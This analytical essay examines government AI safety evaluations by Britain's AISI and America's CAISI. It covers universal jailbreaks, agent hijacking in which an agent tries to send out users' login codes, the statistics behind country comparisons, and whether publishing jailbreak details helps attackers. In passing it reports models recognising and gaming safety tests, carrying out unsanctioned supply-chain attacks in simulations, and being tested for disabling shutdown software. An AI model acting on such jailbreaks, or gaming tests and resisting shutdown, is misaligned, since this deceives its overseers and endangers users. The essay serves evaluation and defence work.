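According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far. The testers often needed only hours, although they had information that outside attackers would lack. Some of the jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, and added that AISI expected further testing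 to find similar ones.

Other results in the same card look much better. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all their findings before launch. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet AISI's staff kept finding jailbreaks that appeared to reduce the model's ability little or not at all, so a reader who saw only the automated result would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

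OpenAI decided how prominently to present each result. The card opens with the six most important things to know about the model. One is that OpenAI tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and fixes jailbreaks as testers report them. The list omits that a government institute broke the safeguards in every round. That finding appears in a single paragraph much further down, though anyone writing for the public's benefit would probably have put it near the top.

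That paragraph also omits the number of rounds and jailbreaks, the exact times, and how AISI judged the final version. OpenAI described its section on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which contained details that might help attackers. That reasonably justifies withholding attack strings, but hardly the number of rounds. AISI did not fill these gaps on its blog, which listed no separate post about the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks.

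OpenAI deserves some credit for printing that AISI expects the company's safeguards to fail again, which companies usually don't want to disclose. Whether OpenAI chose to be candid or AISI insisted on the sentence, the public learned something that a purely promotional document would have left out.

### Whether a developer can delay or block a report

None of the published accounts describes a right for developers to approve, delay or veto what AISI publishes. Such a right could still exist, because the accounts don't include the terms on which developers grant access.

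The companies have some control over when jailbreaks are disclosed. The public first learned of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 jailbreaks from OpenAI's system cards, on dates that OpenAI chose. By the time the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were disclosed, preview customers had been using the model for about two weeks. OpenAI did not date the rounds of testing, so it is unclear whether AISI had found jailbreaks before the preview began. If it had, those customers went without a warning that AISI could have given them.

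A general veto seems unlikely, because AISI has published plenty that its partners would have preferred to keep quiet. It named Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced the February attack. "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", a post AISI published in September 2026, reported that the model carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A month later, another post examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during one of AISI's tests. Neither post is about jailbreaks, but a company that could block embarrassing reports would surely have blocked these.

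A more likely influence is AISI's own caution. Because a developer can stop inviting the institute, AISI's staff might leave the wording of a jailbreak finding to the company without being asked. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this restraint from a formal agreement to let the developer speak first. AISI had less reason for restraint with Moonshot, because there is no sign that the company had given it any special access to lose. It assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 under its own name a week after the model's release.

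## Can readers trust comparisons between domestic and foreign models?

AISI leaves out model names when it compares safeguards, so readers can't use its figures to rank one country's models against another's, but CAISI includes them. In CAISI's best-known comparison, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Most readers will conclude that Chinese safeguards are far worse than American ones. Whether they are right depends partly on how CAISI tests models and which of its tests are public.

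### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI describes its method in the appendix to its report on GLM-5.2. For the cyber test, it wrote 30 requests covering attack planning, malicious code, sabotage and getting past common defences. Attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge, so CAISI gave every request a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose to rule out an innocent reading. Because CAISI keeps the requests private, developers can't train their models to refuse those particular ones, but outsiders also can't check whether the requests are any good.

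For each model, CAISI reported the result for whichever of the 30 public jailbreaks worked best. This was sensible, because an attacker would also keep whatever worked. If CAISI had used the same jailbreak on every model, the scores would have depended heavily on which developers had already trained their models against it.

CAISI accessed the Chinese and American models differently. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without filters. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, with the same filters that ordinary customers face. The American scores therefore reflect both model-level and system-level safeguards, while the Chinese scores reflect only model-level safeguards.

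Suppose one film studio lets people download its chatbot, while another runs its chatbot on its own servers and has a separate program check every reply for spoilers. If the second chatbot reveals fewer spoilers in practice, fans still can't tell which studio trained its chatbot better, because the checking program may account for the difference.

CAISI explained that it tested the Chinese models in the form people get when they host the models themselves. The comparison is fair for judging that kind of use, because companies and criminals who run GLM-5.2 on their own machines get it without filters.

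The test doesn't show what happens on Z.ai's own service or on other companies' services that host GLM-5.2. Those services may have filters that CAISI never encountered. CAISI acknowledged in the appendix that testing them might give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". The scores therefore may not apply to a website that offers GLM-5.2.

The GLM-5.2 safeguard tests also compared only open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones, so differences in nationality can't be separated from differences in openness. A fairer test of whether Chinese developers train worse refusals would compare open-weight models from both countries. CAISI had the means to do this in 2025, because the four American models in its DeepSeek evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But CAISI's announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models.

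In both evaluations, the American models came only from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose protections AISI cited as examples of progress. Two companies are a poor sample of American developers, since AISI's timings varied tenfold between the newest models from different companies. CAISI did not include Meta or xAI, whose models might have done much worse.

On the other hand, CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that it had set up the model correctly. It ran the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and noted that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An evaluator that wanted to make GLM-5.2 look worse could have left out that prompt with few readers noticing.

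### What 30 requests can show

Suppose a model answers 27 of the 30 requests, or 90%. Those 30 stand in for all the similar requests that attackers might make, and a different 30 would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh requests and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

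$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the observed rate (0.9), *n* is the number of requests (30) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 74% to 97%.

A second model that answers 24 of the 30 has an interval of about 63% to 90%, which overlaps the first model's interval too much to justify ranking the two. A third model that answers two of the 30 has an interval of about 2% to 21%, far below the first model's. Thirty requests are therefore enough to distinguish a model that nearly always answers from one that nearly always refuses, but too few to separate two models with similar scores. The announcement of the DeepSeek results doesn't state the number of requests, but even with only 30, a gap between 94% and 8% would be much too large to be due to chance.

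These intervals are also accurate only if the requests are unrelated. If 10 of the 30 are variations on one idea, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other nine, so the test provides less information than 30 unrelated requests would.

Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can also exaggerate how well it works. Suppose each jailbreak truly works on 10% of requests and their results are independent. On a test of 30 requests, each would get three answers on average, but some would get more by luck, and the evaluator would pick the luckiest. The chance that any one jailbreak gets five answers or fewer is 92.7%, so the chance that all 30 do is 0.927^30, or about 10%. The top scorer therefore has about a 90% chance of getting at least six answers. On average it would score about 22%, more than twice its true rate. If the evaluator retested it on 30 new requests, its score would average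 10%.

CAISI took this precaution in its hijacking tests. It used one set of scenarios to pick the best of 31 public attacks and another set to measure that attack's success. For the jailbreak test, CAISI wrote only that it reported the rate "after selecting the most effective" jailbreak for each model. It may have retested the selected jailbreaks on different requests without saying so, or it may have used the same 30 requests to choose each jailbreak and to score it.

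The comparison between countries would probably hold either way, because choosing the luckiest jailbreak raises every model's score. In the same imaginary test, a model that every jailbreak truly beats 90% of the time would score about 99%, and one that every jailbreak truly beats 10% of the time would score about 22%. The gap between them would shrink slightly, from 80 points to 77. The individual scores are less reliable, and a security team could make a different decision at 22% than at 10%. GLM-5.2's good result is more reliable than most, because a lucky jailbreak would have made the model look worse than it is.

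CAISI could have made these comparisons easier to judge by printing more numbers. In its GLM-5.2 report, it explains the error bars on its charts of capability and hijacking but mentions none for its charts of jailbreak compliance. It says only that GLM-5.2 complied with "a low percentage of requests", so readers have to estimate the rate from the height of a bar. According to NIST's summary of CAISI's own guidance on evaluation, results are sounder when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse them.

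Ratios need the same care because they leave out the underlying rates. CAISI announced its hijacking result for DeepSeek only as a ratio ("12 times more likely"), but TechRepublic gives one pair of rates. An agent built on DeepSeek R1 tried to send out its user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. That difference is large and worrying, but the DeepSeek agent didn't try to send the codes in most of the tests, which the ratio doesn't show.

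Readers should also avoid comparing models' scores across reports. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for Chrome. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, released six days later, gives the same model 24% on the same test and doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points in the joint assessment. Using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report would widen that lead to almost 11 points. CAISI warned against such comparisons in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, noting that it had expanded its set of censorship questions and that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

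### Compliance and useful help

A compliance rate counts all answers, including useless ones. For example, if a film fan tricks a studio's chatbot into naming the murderer and it names the wrong character, that counts as compliance even though the chatbot hasn't spoiled the film.

CAISI measured compliance and detail separately. It used AI models to grade whether each answer fully complied. For detail, it listed relevant keywords for each request and calculated the share that appeared in the answer. Without the keyword measure, CAISI would have missed the loss of detail in GLM-5.2's jailbroken answers.

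Keywords are only a rough sign of usefulness, because an answer can mention every relevant tool but put the steps in an order that would never work. CAISI also doesn't say whether it chose the "most effective" jailbreak by compliance or by detail. If it chose by compliance, another of the 30 jailbreaks may have produced fewer but better answers, and an attacker might prefer that one. The exploit-writing tasks avoid most of these problems, because a program either exploits the flaw or doesn't.

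Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less detailed, but AISI found that the jailbroken models it tested were almost as accurate as similar models without safeguards. Two models with the same compliance rate could therefore differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, and the announcement of the DeepSeek results gives only the rate.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes research in which Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may refuse requests that it would answer for a real user. If American models still recognise tests more often, their scores could somewhat overstate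 their safety. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in CAISI's tests, but it could hardly account for the whole difference between 8% and 94%.

### What the centre gains by publishing

CAISI must assess both American and Chinese AI systems, but the AI Action Plan's order to publish evaluations, as CAISI describes it, applies to Chinese models. An official who finds a flaw in a Chinese model therefore has a presidential order to publish it, while publishing a flaw in an American model could strain CAISI's voluntary relationship with the developer.

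Reports on Chinese models also win the centre support in Congress. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the first report would build backing for bipartisan efforts to keep DeepSeek off government devices. It also quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, who said the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids".

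This kind of support became valuable in June 2026. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In a letter released by his office, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He praised its work with American developers in general terms, but the only evaluations he cited were two of DeepSeek. He credited CAISI's findings about DeepSeek with helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

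A senator's support is valuable to a small centre with no permanent director. Wanting that support could skew comparisons even if nobody falsifies a score, because staff who know which reports attract praise may spend more time on those reports or look harder for flaws in the models they cover.

Ministers can also overstate an evaluator's findings. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the DeepSeek announcement that the report "is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In the same announcement, CAISI used milder wording, saying that DeepSeek's models "lag behind" in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick also said that the weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company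 and none from outside China and the United States, so its results could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

Some news outlets then reported the minister's view as the finding. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote in a headline that the CAISI report found that American AI dominates. TechRepublic was more careful and attributed the warning about "dangerous and shortsighted" reliance to Lutnick, but placed it directly under its headline.

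British ministers did something similar, but in the models' favour, when they said safeguards on mostly American models were making "huge strides". The US government wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI and the British government wanted to reassure the public about partners' products, so each emphasised the reading that suited its policy. CAISI's later pages on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 include no quotation from a minister, which makes them easier to trust.

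### How equal models can look unequal

Even if every published score is correct, the choice of what to publish can mislead. For example, an evaluator might test 40 domestic and 40 foreign models and find that 20 in each group fail badly. It publishes all 20 foreign failures but only five of the domestic ones, and reports the rest privately to the developers. Readers see four times as many foreign failures and conclude that foreign models are much worse. They could spot the problem only if they knew how many models the evaluator had tested.

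CAISI's published work shows some signs of this pattern. NIST's incomplete list of that work includes no evaluation devoted to an American model since the centre took the name CAISI in June 2025, although the reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. The first three evaluations listed after the reported order to stop publishing were all of Chinese models. Outsiders also can't easily find out what the government has learned about American models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House, despite an earlier agreement, withheld key documents about its voluntary testing framework from the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

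CAISI does publish some weaknesses in American models. In a study of agent hijacking, it named Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model behind the agents it tested. It also disclosed two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had fixed them. But readers who learn of an American flaw after it has been fixed, in an account of successful cooperation, will probably be less alarmed than readers who learn of a foreign model's flaws in an evaluation titled "Shortcomings and Risks".

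Selective publication affects the impression readers get from a series of reports. It has much less effect on a comparison within one report, such as 94% against 8%, where CAISI gave both groups of models the same kind of test and published both results. AISI avoided the problem in its public overview by reporting on every system it had tested, so readers know it didn't leave out any that resisted jailbreaking.

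### Why the gap is probably real

Other testers have found the same weakness in DeepSeek's models. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had sent DeepSeek R1 50 common jailbreak prompts, eight months before CAISI's first report. The model blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least some resistance. With 50 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is about 93% to 100%. Cisco sells security products, so it also benefits when people worry about AI models, but it is independent of the Commerce Department.

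CAISI's decision not to test models through the developers' own services matters less for DeepSeek than it might have. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attacks through DeepSeek's official service got past the safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts, with little loss in the quality of the answers. Any filters DeepSeek ran around the model at the time didn't stop these attacks. The same may not be true of Z.ai or Moonshot.

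Chinese evaluators have also criticised DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group found better safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, but that the model would still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. The group is unlikely to have wanted to help American industry. Its tests differed from CAISI's and included whether the model could disable software meant to shut it down, so they support the general conclusion that DeepSeek's controls are weak more than any particular jailbreak rate.

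Readers would also have little else to go on if CAISI stopped. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found that only 31 had a published safety result that anyone could match to the specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those 31, the result was available by the day of release. The companies may have run tests in private. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so customers would have learned more from even a biased outside test with public methods than they did from Z.ai.

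CAISI publishes much of its method. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI said it had committed to its capability tests before seeing the results. It also printed DeepSeek's own figures, which made the model look much stronger, beside the tests on which the model did worse. Outsiders have to take the commitment on trust, since CAISI didn't point to a public record of it, and at least one of the tests is private. But CAISI also published favourable findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost and GLM-5.2's robustness, neither of which helped the minister's case.

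Britain's AISI and America's CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 together. AISI has less to gain than CAISI from making a Chinese model look bad, though it isn't neutral, because Britain is an American ally and AISI depends on American developers for access. The joint evaluation still makes distortion less likely, because AISI would have had to go along with it.

### Critics and their answers

Some Chinese commentators see American warnings about Chinese AI as a pretext. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the business news site Huxiu, is a Chinese translation of a CNAS report on the risks of Chinese AI. In a preface, the journal 文化纵横, which made the translation, argues that American hawks list security threats to lobby their government to hold China back. It asks readers to treat the report as a display of American thinking, not as objective fact.

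The journal has a point about motives, and Lutnick's remarks support it. But it is criticizing a think tank that openly argues for policies against Chinese developers, whereas CAISI publishes test results that others can partly check. The preface also doesn't dispute any particular score. A hostile motive is a good reason to examine a measurement closely, and other people who ran similar tests of DeepSeek's safeguards got similar results.

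American critics worry more about who controls the centre. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the centre's independence after officials began answering informally to a White House office. If that office influences which results the centre publishes, selective publication gets worse, and better statistics within each report won't fix it. The centre could partly answer this criticism by publicly listing every model it tests, including American ones, even when it keeps the results private.

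The CNAS report proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment, covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking, within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. CAISI spent a month on GLM-5.2, which gave it time to check its set-up against Z.ai's own figures and measure hijacking on new scenarios. The two institutes spent a week on Kimi K3, called the result preliminary, and estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. With three days, an evaluator would probably have to drop more of the checks that make a comparison trustworthy.

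## Does a public report protect people or help attackers?

Even an accurate report protects people only if some of its readers can act on it, and attackers may read it too. If an institute announces that public jailbreaks work on a model, a company using the model learns that it needs a filter, but criminals also learn that they can use existing attacks instead of inventing their own.

### Who can act on a warning

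Companies that build products on a foreign model have the most options. They can pick another model if they are still choosing, or, if they already use it, add filters or limit what an agent running on it can reach. A warning is more useful before a company commits, because models are hard to remove later. DoorDash, an American food delivery company that has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, estimates that it could take six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). At Airbnb, Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts.

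Companies have more reason to act on findings about hijacking, which endangers their own customers, than on compliance rates. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, doubts that companies will respond to warnings at all. He expects them to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). He may be too pessimistic, since Airbnb has at least limited one risk to its customers by running its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which makes it much less likely that their data will be sent to China.

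Government procurement offices can refuse to buy a product or ban it from official devices. They need very little detail, because a score is enough to justify choosing something else.

Network defenders, such as a bank's security staff, can't choose which model an attacker uses or repair it. They can install software updates sooner and watch for automated attacks. A report on a model's hacking ability is more useful to them than a jailbreak rate, but it still gives them only a general reason to act faster. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Less than two weeks later, news emerged of breaches at South Korean banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hackers exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The attacker's tools included GLM-5.3. One of the compromised systems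 was a loan inquiry service for brokers, and the bank couldn't have learned from any test of a model that it needed to check that service.

The developer needs more detail than anyone else, because it can't repair a flaw from a score.

### Have past reports changed anything?

Most of the known government bans on DeepSeek came before CAISI's first report. Tennessee blocked DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, according to a timeline by the state. The timeline also lists bans by Taiwan, Australia, South Korea, the Pentagon, NASA and several American states from early February onwards. CAISI published its jailbreak results eight months after Tennessee's ban.

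The reports have been more useful to politicians who already wanted restrictions, as Darin LaHood's response to the first one showed. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited NIST's finding that Z.ai's newest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). CAISI's findings may have made such proposals easier to defend, but it is hard to find an official who changed a decision because of the findings.

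Businesses kept adopting Chinese models. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. CAISI's first report came out only three months before the end of that period, so the rise doesn't show that businesses ignored CAISI. In November 2026, after six reports, the House committees still found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, but adoption might have grown faster without the reports. The six reports also don't cover the most widely used models, Alibaba's Qwen, which Fedasiuk says have been downloaded over 700 million times. Airbnb's assistant runs on one of them.

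The best evidence on whether reports improve later safeguards comes from DeepSeek, and it is discouraging. CAISI announced in September 2025 that common jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's models. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request when asked plainly. But a jailbreak published for an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, worked every time without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

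That jailbreak was online in the exact form an attacker would use, so DeepSeek's engineers could have read it and trained V4 Pro to resist it. More detail in CAISI's report might therefore not have helped. DeepSeek may have had other priorities, or nobody there may have noticed one post among many. A private message from a government institute would at least have been harder to miss.

Nothing connects Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 a month earlier.

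### When publication favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these benefits against the help that publication gives attackers. The paper is about AI research and was written after OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but most of its questions also apply to jailbreaks.

For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other, and whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers of middling skill, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Experts would have found the attack themselves, and beginners may not understand the description. The zone is wider if the publisher releases a working tool, which beginners can use, or an idea that only a handful of experts could have had,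 which is new to almost everyone else.

How much a public report helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the flaw, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. These factors favor publishing software flaws. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The same factors weigh against publishing flaws in locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

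A closed model is more like software, although the repair is usually less complete than a software patch. An open-weight model is more like the locks, but a building's owner wants better locks, while an attacker who has downloaded a model doesn't want to replace it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in ordinary computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That reason is stronger for fraud than for hacking, because when a jailbroken model helps someone break into a network, the network's owner can still patch the software the attacker is trying to exploit.

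They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". State evaluators could make the same mistake. If a dozen institutes each publish a little more detail because they expect the others to, attackers get much more detail than any one institute would have released alone.

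### What attackers already know

Some attackers clearly don't need a government report to find a weak model. In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that hackers linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said they prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He said hackers also want Western models, but need much more effort to get past the safeguards.

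TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek throughout their operations, though it couldn't always tell which model a group had used. Hackers who work with a model every day can find out for themselves what it refuses, so they would have learned very little from CAISI's 94% figure.

Weaker safeguards were only one reason hackers chose DeepSeek, which is also cheap to run and easy to customise. TeamT5 had found no incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers. Some groups used ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude Code despite their stronger safeguards.

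The South Korean case is similar. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with some help from GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' summary of an investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). If the attacker had followed CAISI's ranking of open-weight models by hacking ability, they would presumably have relied mainly on GLM-5.3. Ordinary criminals have also used DeepSeek to write programs that steal passwords and payment data, according to research by the security firm Check Point cited in CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

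But state-backed hackers are the attackers least likely to learn anything from a report. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others are less skilled. After the bank breaches, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people could now use AI to hack easily "even without specialized skills". These newer attackers may not know which model to choose or which jailbreaks work, and they could learn both from a report. TeamT5's findings also suggest that attackers consider safeguards when choosing a model, so a ranking could influence those who haven't yet chosen.

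### The hazard at each level of detail

General scores, the lowest of the five levels of detail, help defenders more than attackers. A procurement office can act on a score alone, while an attacker who learns which model is weakest still has to find a jailbreak that works on it. The score saves the attacker at most an afternoon of testing for open-weight models, but it could save more for closed ones, because attackers who try jailbreaks on several services risk losing an account on each. Naming the weakest closed model before its developer can respond would therefore direct attackers to a flaw that the developer might have been able to fix.

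When a report announces that a jailbreak exists, attackers learn that a search will succeed. This is rarely news, because AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The announcement matters more if the model had a reputation for being hard to break, or if the report includes how long the search took. Reading that government experts needed six hours may put amateurs off, while reading that it took fifteen minutes with something from the internet encourages them to try.

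Whether to disclose the type of jailbreak is harder to judge, because knowing it helps both skilled defenders and skilled attackers. The danger depends on how much work a skilled attacker who hadn't thought of the jailbreak would still have to do to build it. For AISI's automated attack, that was a great deal of work, but a one-sentence description of a simpler technique might be enough for an attacker to reproduce it.

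Anyone can find public jailbreaks online, but an attacker doesn't know which works best on which model. If CAISI had named which of its 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model, it would have given attackers that information without revealing any new jailbreaks. Developers could have used the same information, but CAISI could have sent it to them privately.

Sample outputs are useful as proof. A sceptical company may dismiss a compliance rate but take notice of a page of accurate instructions for attacking a power station. However, an institute that publishes those instructions gives them to attackers, who then don't need the jailbreak to get them. Even a heavily edited sample can reveal something about the jailbreak, because models often repeat part of the request in their answers.

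The attack string helps more attackers than any other level of detail, because using it takes almost no skill. It is also what most defenders need least. A procurement office has no use for it. A company that deploys the model could use it to test a filter, and the developer could use it to fix the model, but an institute can send it to both privately.

FAR.AI's results show that a jailbreak string can also work on a newer model than the one it was written for. The published jailbreak for V3.2 worked on V4 Pro, so an institute that publishes a string for an old model because everyone has moved to a newer one may be helping attackers jailbreak that one too. If the newer model has open weights, the institute can't undo this. FAR.AI says it tells developers about flaws they can patch and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones more widely, so that companies and policymakers can make informed decisions.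 The flaw in V4 Pro fit both categories, because DeepSeek could have blocked the published jailbreak on its own service but not on downloaded copies.

Withholding the jailbreak string protects people less when attackers can remove the model's safeguards altogether. The House committees say someone could remove them from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That is cheap for a criminal gang, but it also takes some technical skill, while pasting in a string requires neither money nor skill. The string is therefore most useful to attackers who can't or won't modify the model themselves.

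### Attacks after software flaws become public

There don't seem to be any good measurements of how misuse of a model changes after an institute reports a jailbreak. The closest evidence comes from software.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times. Among flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that were not already under attack, 42% of exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure.

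The figure of 100,000 is the upper end of the range, and it counts different malicious files, not victims. Some of the files may have been repackaged copies, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that copying explains the whole increase. The study also offers little evidence about announcements that give only a score, because public disclosure of a software flaw usually reveals which program to attack and roughly how, which is closer to publishing the type of jailbreak or the string.

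An earlier study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), found a different pattern. Attacks on secret flaws increased slowly until the flaws were published, then fell rapidly. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but patching one that had been secret caused a spike, followed by a gradual decline. One likely reason for the spike is that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the company repaired, then attack customers who haven't updated.

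Closed models largely avoid this last problem. When a developer changes a filter on its own servers, attackers have no new file to examine, so quietly fixing a jailbreak is less risky than releasing a software patch. With an open-weight model, attackers can compare the old weights with the new ones.

The timing of publication seems to matter a great deal for working attack code. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 software flaws that attackers had exploited. When someone published exploit code before a patch existed, attackers gained an average head start of 47 days, and security teams took longer to fix the flaw even once they had the patch. The researchers acknowledged that published code helps security products recognise attacks, so part of the apparent increase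 in attacks may be better detection. An attack string for an open-weight model is like exploit code for a flaw that will never get a patch, so attackers keep their head start indefinitely.

Supporters of full disclosure reply that publicity forces companies to fix their products. Bilge and Dumitras agree that software makers treat flaws as more urgent when they are public or about to become public. But a 2016 analysis on the blog The Shape of Code appeared to contradict the belief that public disclosure brings faster patches. It used American data from 2001 to 2003, taken from another study by Arora, Telang and two colleagues. A simple comparison like this can mislead, because researchers may publish minor flaws freely and report dangerous ones privately, and companies would then fix the private ones faster because they are more dangerous. Publicity may still push some companies to act, but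 DeepSeek left the jailbreak working even after it was published.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how these considerations combine. Suppose 5,000 companies offer an open-weight model through their services, and 200 attackers a year would succeed in using a jailbreak against it even if the institute published nothing. Announcing that the jailbreak exists would raise that number to 220, and publishing the string would raise it to 600. After either kind of publication, 500 of the companies would add filters that stop the jailbreak.

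Suppose also that the attackers are spread evenly across the 5,000 services and that those who meet a filter give up. The filters then stop 10% of them. If *A* is the number of attackers who would succeed without filters and *f* is the share that filters stop, the number who succeed is

$$A(1-f)$$

If the institute announces that the jailbreak exists, 220 × 0.9 = 198 attackers succeed, two fewer than if it had said nothing. If it publishes the string, 600 × 0.9 = 540 succeed. The announcement breaks even if about 455 companies install filters. Publishing the string would break even, and so could be justified, only if it persuaded two-thirds of the companies (3,334) to install them.

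The announcement's small benefit can disappear if attackers avoid the filters. If half of the attackers who meet a filter move to a service without one, the filters stop only 5%, and the total is 209, slightly worse than silence. The total is the same if half of all the attackers run the model on their own machines, where the companies' filters don't affect them. An announcement about an open-weight model therefore has to help in other ways, for example by persuading companies not to adopt the model or network owners to patch their software sooner.

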